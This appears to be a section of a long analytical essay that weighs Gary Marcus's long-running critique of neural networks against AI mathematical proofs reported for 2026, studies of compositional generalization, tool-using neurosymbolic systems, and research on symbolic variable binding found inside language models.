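Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the Riemann proof had introduced no new techniques or concepts. The proof had been released only two days earlier, and almost nobody had understood any of it. Other AI proofs had already produced new ideas. The Unique Games argument, for example, depends on a code, a redundant way of writing information so that a few random checks reveal errors. Moshkovitz, who knew the codes that earlier researchers had tried, called this one "completely new" and "bizarre".

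Matrix multiplication is perhaps an even better example. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a faster method that takes about n^2.81. Researchers kept lowering the exponent without knowing where it would stop. Many expected 2, and Aaronson had often heard colleagues say so with "extreme confidence". In November OpenAI released an AI proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, whereas a system that only repeated the opinions in its training data would have answered 2. Leaving constant factors aside, an exponent of 9/4 means about 5.6 million steps for n = 1,000 instead of a billion.

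Marcus compared the Riemann proof to the 1997 chess victory of IBM's Deep Blue, which he described as special-purpose brute force that led to little else. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had made the same comparison in September about an AI proof on the equations of fluid motion, but according to Scientific American he meant nearly the opposite, that it was a turning point. Deep Blue is a poor match for Claude in one respect, because it could only play chess, while Rubinstein used Claude and two other companies' systems to write a 265-page draft guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Marcus has a stronger argument when he says that success in mathematics, where a program can check every step, may not carry over to medicine or business.

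De Toffoli and Duede set a higher standard in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof must give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not done so. This is a partly fair description of mathematics in late 2026, since even Rubinstein's guide still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright. But whether people have learned anything from a proof is a separate question from whether the system that produced it can reason.

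Taken literally, Marcus's challenge for a neural network to invent mathematics or astronomy remains unmet. The networks learned from mathematics that people had written, and they answered questions that people had asked. None of them started without mathematics and came up with numbers, geometry or the idea of a proof. Inventing astronomy is further away still, because a network would have to decide what to observe in the sky and then find the pattern in the records. But no single person has ever invented mathematics from nothing either. If Marcus meant that a network would never do important, original mathematics, he was wrong.

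### New combinations and unusual angles

Once people know what "dax" means, they understand "dax twice". In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether recurrent networks could do the same. The networks learned to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When the test commands were a random sample, the best networks got more than 99% right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" only by itself and on other verbs in many combinations. On new commands such as "jump twice", the best score was about 1%. This was probably the strongest recent evidence Marcus had, because the training data included every word in the test and the networks still failed.

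In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a different kind of training could fix the problem. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 100,000 small puzzles. Each puzzle had its own made-up language, in which words stood for colors or for operations on colors. The network had to work out the rules from a few examples and translate new phrases. Lake and Baroni concluded that it combined words about as systematically as people do.

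Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, re-examined that network and were not convinced. In one puzzle, "fep" meant "repeat the color twice" and "gazzer" meant "repeat it three times". The network kept confusing the two words and answered only 41% of that puzzle's test questions correctly. It scored 52% and 54% on two other puzzles. Woydt and colleagues also found that in 179 of the 200 test puzzles, the combination of rules had already appeared in training under other names, so a good score could come partly from memory.

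The second finding is more damaging than the first. The low scores come from the three worst puzzles out of 200, and people make mistakes on such puzzles too. But if most of the test repeats the training data in altered form, it can't show much about how the network handles new combinations. Woydt and colleagues also claim that no modern neural network has achieved systematic compositionality. Their test of one small network trained on color puzzles is far too narrow to support that claim, which is also hard to reconcile with the proofs of 2026, which apply known rules in new combinations for millions of lines.

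In 2018 Michael Alcorn and colleagues rendered three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects, such as school buses, from random angles. A leading image classifier got 97% of the poses wrong. The overturned school bus in Marcus's 2018 essay came from this work.

Abbas and Deny ran a similar test on 38 newer networks in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (2023). Turning the objects to odd angles lowered accuracy by an average of 29.5%. The size of the drop depended largely on the amount of training data and little on the network's design. The best network had trained on about 300 million images, and its accuracy fell by 14.5%, about half the average, so far more data reduced the weakness without removing it. That pattern is still informative, although these networks are also old by now and the exact figures probably don't apply to current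 models.

### What more data can and cannot do

That pattern could mean that the larger network had learned how objects look when they turn over, or just that its training data included more overturned objects.

Rocha and colleagues give a mathematical reason to suspect the second explanation. Many simple networks can only draw a curve as a chain of straight segments. If a segment has width h and joins two points on the curve, the largest error along it is at most

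h² × (largest value of |f″|) / 8

where f″ measures how sharply the curve bends. For the curve x², f″ is always 2, so a segment of width 1 is off by at most 0.25 and a segment of width 0.5 by at most 0.0625. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with room for twelve bends to draw this curve. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052. The networks used almost the same number of bends as before, but the extra data showed them where to put the bends.

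Beyond the last training point, the final segment continues in a straight line. Suppose the network is trained on y = x² up to x = 3, where the curve has height 9 and slope 6. At x = 10, a network that continues the line gives 9 + 6 × 7 = 51, but the right answer is 100. A million more examples below x = 3 wouldn't help. In another experiment, groups of such networks gave wrong answers with high confidence far from their data, so agreement among them didn't show that they were right.

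This account is convincing for small networks that produce an answer in one pass. It's less convincing for language models, which Rocha and colleagues did not test. A language model can square an unfamiliar number by writing out the multiplication in small, familiar steps, one digit at a time, so it doesn't need to extend a curve.

The same trick explains how the 2026 proofs can be impressive without refuting Marcus's narrowest claim. By his 1998 definition, a new arrangement of familiar features still lies inside the training space. Most of a proof is a new arrangement of familiar symbols and kinds of steps, so a network could prove the Riemann hypothesis without extrapolating. The binary-number example from 1998 still stands, but the limit it shows matters less now, because new arrangements turned out to include solutions to some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

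The definition also weakens Marcus's school bus example. If the features are pixels, an overturned bus is inside the training space too, since each pixel has already taken every brightness. It lies outside only if the network represents the bus's orientation as a feature. So the failures in vision can't all be cases of the 1998 limit, and there was never a strong reason to think that more data or better training wouldn't reduce them.

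More training therefore seems to have made odd cases rarer, as with the rotated objects, and taught networks general methods that they can apply to problems nobody had solved. Memorization alone can't explain the proofs of those problems, because they weren't in the training data.

Reliability has improved less clearly than ability. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts for errors within a day of releasing them in October, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That rate is low, but it covers only the first day, when people had barely begun to read the papers. Aaronson noted that by 20 November several AI results had needed retracting, none of which had come with a machine-checked proof.

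## Does capable AI need symbols as well as neural networks?

Lean, the program that checks such proofs, isn't a neural network. It applies fixed rules, which it didn't learn from examples, to exact expressions. When Claude writes a proof and Lean verifies it, the pair looks a lot like the hybrid Marcus wanted. Whether it is one depends on what he meant by saying that intelligent systems need symbols. He might have meant that engineers must build symbolic parts into the design, or only that a network needs symbolic tools attached, such as a calculator or a proof checker. Or he might have meant that symbolic structure must exist somewhere inside the network, even if nobody put it there.

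*The Next Decade in AI*, which Marcus finished seven weeks after his last Medium essay on the subject, supports all of these to some degree. He recommended building symbols in, and several of his examples of successful hybrids were networks with a tool attached. But he made his prediction about a system's internal workings, writing that "any robust system will have some sort of mechanism for variable binding". By his own test, the mechanism counts even if a network develops it by accident. His claim about what AI needs is therefore much weaker than his advice about how to build it, and a system built without following the advice could still prove the claim right.

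### The hybrid Marcus proposed

The paper describes four steps towards "robust" AI, meaning AI that can reliably apply what it knows in new situations. The first is a hybrid architecture, which would give a learning system the generality of algebraic rules. Marcus mentioned a neural network that could add as many as six ones but failed with seven or more. Symbolic programs had the opposite weakness, because they did not in themselves provide a way to learn.

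The other steps are to give the hybrid a large store of abstract knowledge, ways of reasoning with it, and "cognitive models", which are running records of the people and things in a situation. Marcus thought GPT-2 lacked such records. When he wrote in a prompt that he had left his clothes at the dry cleaner's and hadn't picked them up, and asked where they were, the model produced "at my mom's house".

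Marcus and two colleagues had written general rules about containers for the store of knowledge, for example that a closed container completely surrounds a cavity. With enough rules like this, a robot might work out how to pour from a strange kettle with a hidden spout. But he didn't want people to type in everything. Doug Lenat's team had been trying to do that with the Cyc project since 1984, and it had taken thousands of person-years. Cyc could draw subtle conclusions about *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after people had translated the story into formal logic by hand. Marcus wanted systems to learn most facts and to start with built-in frameworks for time, space and causality.

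In the Montreal debate, Bengio accepted convolution as a built-in feature because it takes only "three lines of code", but he worried about adding much more. Marcus answered that engineers should ask which built-in knowledge would help learning most, rather than how little they could build in.

As far as their developers have said, the leading systems of 2026 don't follow this plan. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) says that the best systems have no explicit symbolic structure, even in areas long regarded as symbolic, such as language and mathematics. Marcus can point to one partial exception, attention, which *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) also likens to a technique of symbolic computing. But attention has no built-in knowledge of everyday objects, time or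 causes.

Marcus wrote in 2020 that waiting for reasoning and cognitive models to emerge from ever more text was "like waiting for a miracle". Developers have since added other kinds of training, so more text alone was not enough. But networks did learn to reason well enough for research mathematics without built-in frameworks, which he clearly didn't expect.

### A robot hand with a solver attached

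Marcus's 2020 list of hybrid systems included AlphaGo, in which neural networks judged Go positions while a conventional program searched through possible moves. It also included Google Search, which combined language networks with a symbolic database of facts. OpenAI's robot hand is the easiest case to analyze because its neural and symbolic parts did very different jobs.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) report that the solver gave the hand a list of simple goals, each to turn the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the cube so that another face was on top. One network estimated the cube's position from three camera images, and another moved the fingers. Sensors inside the cube could measure how far each face had turned. The researchers considered the problem to be "about sensing and control", not about finding the solution.

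According to OpenAI's announcement, the hand succeeded in 60% of attempts, and in 20% with the hardest scrambles. An attempt failed if the hand stalled or dropped the cube, so the failures were in handling the cube, which the networks had learned to do. *Cube Controversy*, another article in The Batch, reports that critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating what it had taught the robot. Their criticism had some merit, since the solver was more than a decade old and involved no learning.

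The solver may not have been necessary. Popular Science's *One more thing artificial intelligence can beat you at* describes how a different team used deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to solve the puzzle itself. The researchers started with cubes a few moves from the solution and gradually made them harder. A system like that may still rely on a conventional search, as AlphaGo did, but no one has to write down how to solve a cube. OpenAI used an existing solver because it was easy and the researchers were interested in how the robot's fingers handled the cube.

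### What the network and the tools did in a 2026 proof

A language model can use a much wider range of tools, because it can write programs for other software to run. To add seven ones, it can write one line of Python. Python then does the addition, and would add seven million ones just as reliably.

Claude's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from August 2026, is a more demanding example. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Claude had to write out a simplified version of his argument in enough detail for Lean to check every step.

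In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days. They defined the concepts, proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. One researcher gave them occasional instructions, mostly about which theorem to prioritize. Anthropic says Lean checked the finished proof, which relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved steps. Another program confirmed that the agents had proved Fermat's Last Theorem and not a slightly different statement.

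The agents also used a less obvious tool, a graph of theorem statements and the links between them, to decide what to prove next. In their first attempts, they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps this graph.

This detail fits Marcus's argument better than Lean does. The agents needed an explicit record of what they had done and what remained, and Marcus attributed GPT-2's mistake about the dry cleaning to the lack of such a record. But needing one is hardly peculiar to neural networks, since mathematicians formalizing the same theorem had an 86-page blueprint for the first phase alone.

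A computer-checked proof needs a checker by definition, so the Fermat project can't show whether AI needs one to discover something new. The evidence on discoveries is mixed. OpenAI says its 2026 proof on the unit distance problem, a question about points in a plane, came from a general-purpose model without a special system for searching through proof strategies, though the model may have run ordinary code. Outside mathematicians checked the result.

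OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to reach their result on the equations of fluid motion, and the Lean version took another 17 hours, according to a passage from OpenAI's report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. So Lean confirmed a proof that the networks had already found. Anthropic reports that in Claude's August work on the Riemann zeta function, other copies of the model did much of the early checking by reviewing the argument, looking for counterexamples and proving the result again from scratch.

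Symbolic tools can help with the search too. Anthropic reports that writing Lean seems to help Claude find new results because Claude can check partial proofs as it goes, and that Claude also writes numerical simulations to see whether it is on the right track. These reports are good evidence that tools are useful, but to find out whether they are necessary, researchers would have to give the same model the same problems with and without them.

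### Does using a tool make a network a hybrid?

Marcus thinks it does. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he wrote that the advance was Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software with Claude. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line file made up largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He called this classical symbolic AI and wrote that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. He also counted as neurosymbolic AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, and Code Interpreter, which lets a chatbot run programs. In his view, whenever a model calls code, symbolic AI does an important part of the work.

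The leaked file is weak evidence because it shows only that Claude Code contains a lot of ordinary programming, as every application does, not that this programming is why it works well. Marcus had pointed out in 2020 that symbol-manipulating software runs virtually all of the world's neural networks. If that were enough to make a system a hybrid, his 1998 network that couldn't copy odd numbers would be one too. The term "hybrid" is useful only if the symbolic part does some of the reasoning, as the Rubik's Cube solver did and as Lean does when it rejects a faulty proof step.

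Marcus was already counting the robot hand and Google Search as hybrids in 2020, so some readers were not quite fair when they accused him of retreating to a weaker claim. They said he had spent years calling language models the wrong approach and was now satisfied with one that runs code. The better objection is that a network with tools is not the architecture he proposed, which would reason symbolically over explicit models of the world, using a large store of abstract knowledge. In the Fermat project, the network chose the approach, wrote the definitions and found the arguments, while Lean only checked whether each step was valid.

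Marcus partly accepts this. He wrote in April that the first of his four steps had "already come to pass" and that the other three would follow. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he also praised a study in which a hybrid system used nearly a hundred times less energy than a purely neural one. But the hybrid's designers had built it for a particular purpose, and he wanted a general system that could work out what each situation requires.

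Tool use also avoided the difficulty of getting neural networks and symbolic AI to work together in an all-purpose system, which had held back general hybrids. The computer scientist William Regli told Scientific American that building such a system means designing a "two-headed beast". With tools, the connection needs little design because code is text, which language models had already learned to write.

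### Looking for symbols inside the network

The prediction about variable binding is harder to check because a network's internal states are long lists of numbers. McCoy and colleagues, including Paul Smolensky, looked for symbolic structure in these states. Smolensky had worked out in 1990 how such structure could exist in a network.

The difficulty is word order. Suppose a network represents cats as [1, 2], chase as [0, 1] and dogs as [3, 1]. If it represents a sentence by adding up the words, "cats chase dogs" becomes

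[1, 2] + [0, 1] + [3, 1] = [4, 4]

"Dogs chase cats" also adds up to [4, 4], because the order of addition makes no difference. The sum shows which animals are involved but not which is chasing the other.

Smolensky solves this by giving each role a vector too, such as [1, 1] for the subject and [1, −1] for the object. To pair a word with a role, the network multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. For "cats" as the subject, this gives 1 × 1, 1 × 1, 2 × 1 and 2 × 1. The network then adds together the results from the different pairs. The table leaves out the verb because it has the same role in both sentences.

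| | Numbers |
|---|---|
| cats as subject | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| dogs as object | 3, −3, 1, −1 |
| Sum for "cats chase dogs" | 4, −2, 3, 1 |
| dogs as subject | 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| cats as object | 1, −1, 2, −2 |
| Sum for "dogs chase cats" | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

The sums now differ, and the words are recoverable. We can find the subject of the first sentence by taking the numbers two at a time, multiplying each pair by the subject vector and adding: 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2, and 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Halving [2, 4] to correct for the length of the subject vector gives [1, 2], the vector for cats. No single number in the sum stands for cats, so a person reading the list would see no structure.

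McCoy and colleagues tested whether real networks store information in this way. They guessed which roles a network might use, then adjusted the word and role vectors until the sums came as close as possible to the network's own vectors. Finally, they replaced the network's vectors with these sums and checked whether the output was still correct. The substitution could easily have failed, and it did when they gave every word the same role. Using more roles didn't always help. In small networks that manipulated lists of letters, a scheme with 729 roles did worse than one with 21.

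The method worked on seven language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. For most of them, the evidence is indirect. The researchers approximated the vector at the full stop after a sentence or list, and a separately trained network reconstructed the words from that approximation. They tested only one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, while it answered questions in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. When they replaced its vectors for the question with their approximations, its accuracy changed by at most about 2.4 percentage points on average.

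They could also edit the model's internal vectors. From the vectors for "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added "polite" as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then usually responded as if the economists were the polite ones. When the question was −2 + 3 × −4, they changed the 3 to an 8 inside the network, which should have changed the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. The average across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

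One task was especially close to Marcus's prediction. GPT-OSS read a short program that stored two lists under the names x and y and applied a function to one of them. When the researchers edited which variable the function used, the model gave the right answer for the other list in 96 of 100 trials. That is hard to explain unless the model had connected each name with its value, which is variable binding. GPT-OSS is a small model and the questions were short and artificial, so the result is better evidence that networks can develop variable binding than that the strongest ones depend on it.

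### Who can claim the result?

Marcus can claim this result under the test he set in 2020, because a successful network contains parts that do the job of variables and their values, and its answers depend on them. But those parts were produced by gradient training, not built in by hand, and they consist of vectors that the network adds and multiplies. This is very close to Bengio's bet that deep learning would achieve "symbolic-like computation" by other means, so Bengio can claim the result with at least as much justification.

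McCoy and colleagues reject the eliminative view that symbols play no real part, but they also doubt that networks implement a symbol system exactly. They think networks come close to symbol systems without quite becoming them, a position Smolensky called limitivism in 1988. Their edits to GPT-OSS sometimes failed, though they should have worked every time if the model used exact symbols of the kind they had identified. In another test, a decoder trained to reconstruct complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's vectors got 71% right from the real vectors and 96% from the approximations. The approximations seem to have removed noise from a structure that was already there.

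The noise matters for Marcus because he wanted symbols for their reliability in new cases, which a structure learned from examples doesn't guarantee. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop neat combinations only for the words and roles it has seen together. In earlier research, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it appeared as the object. So Marcus may be right that capable networks contain symbols, but those symbols may not provide the main benefit he expected.

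On the other hand, McCoy and colleagues think the imprecision could help networks combine strict rules with the vaguer, statistical side of language, which purely symbolic theories have trouble with.

### Where the structure comes from

Language models learn from sentences, equations and computer programs. People produced most of these using grammar, algebra and programming languages, which are all symbolic systems. Griffiths and colleagues consider this the main reason symbols still matter. They think symbolic theories describe the problems a mind has to solve, while neural networks increasingly explain how it solves them.

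They also argue that networks now pass the tests that once seemed to require symbols in the mind, at least when people are held to the same standard. One such test is producing new structures, and about 67% of GPT-2's sentences had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data. Networks still fall short in combining familiar parts, but people aren't perfectly systematic either.

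This weakens the old argument that human thought must be symbolic because networks can't do the same things, but it doesn't show that human thought isn't symbolic. McCoy co-wrote both papers. The 2026 experiments give symbols a larger role than the 2025 paper did, because they found symbols in the network's internal processing as well as in its training data.

The symbolic training data gives little support to Marcus's case that engineers should build symbols in, because children also grow up surrounded by language and nobody concludes that they didn't learn it. The amount of data that networks still need supports his case better. Griffiths and colleagues note that language models are much less impressive when they train on only as many words as a person needs. Built-in symbolic structure could help a child learn from so little, even if a network with enough text can do without it.
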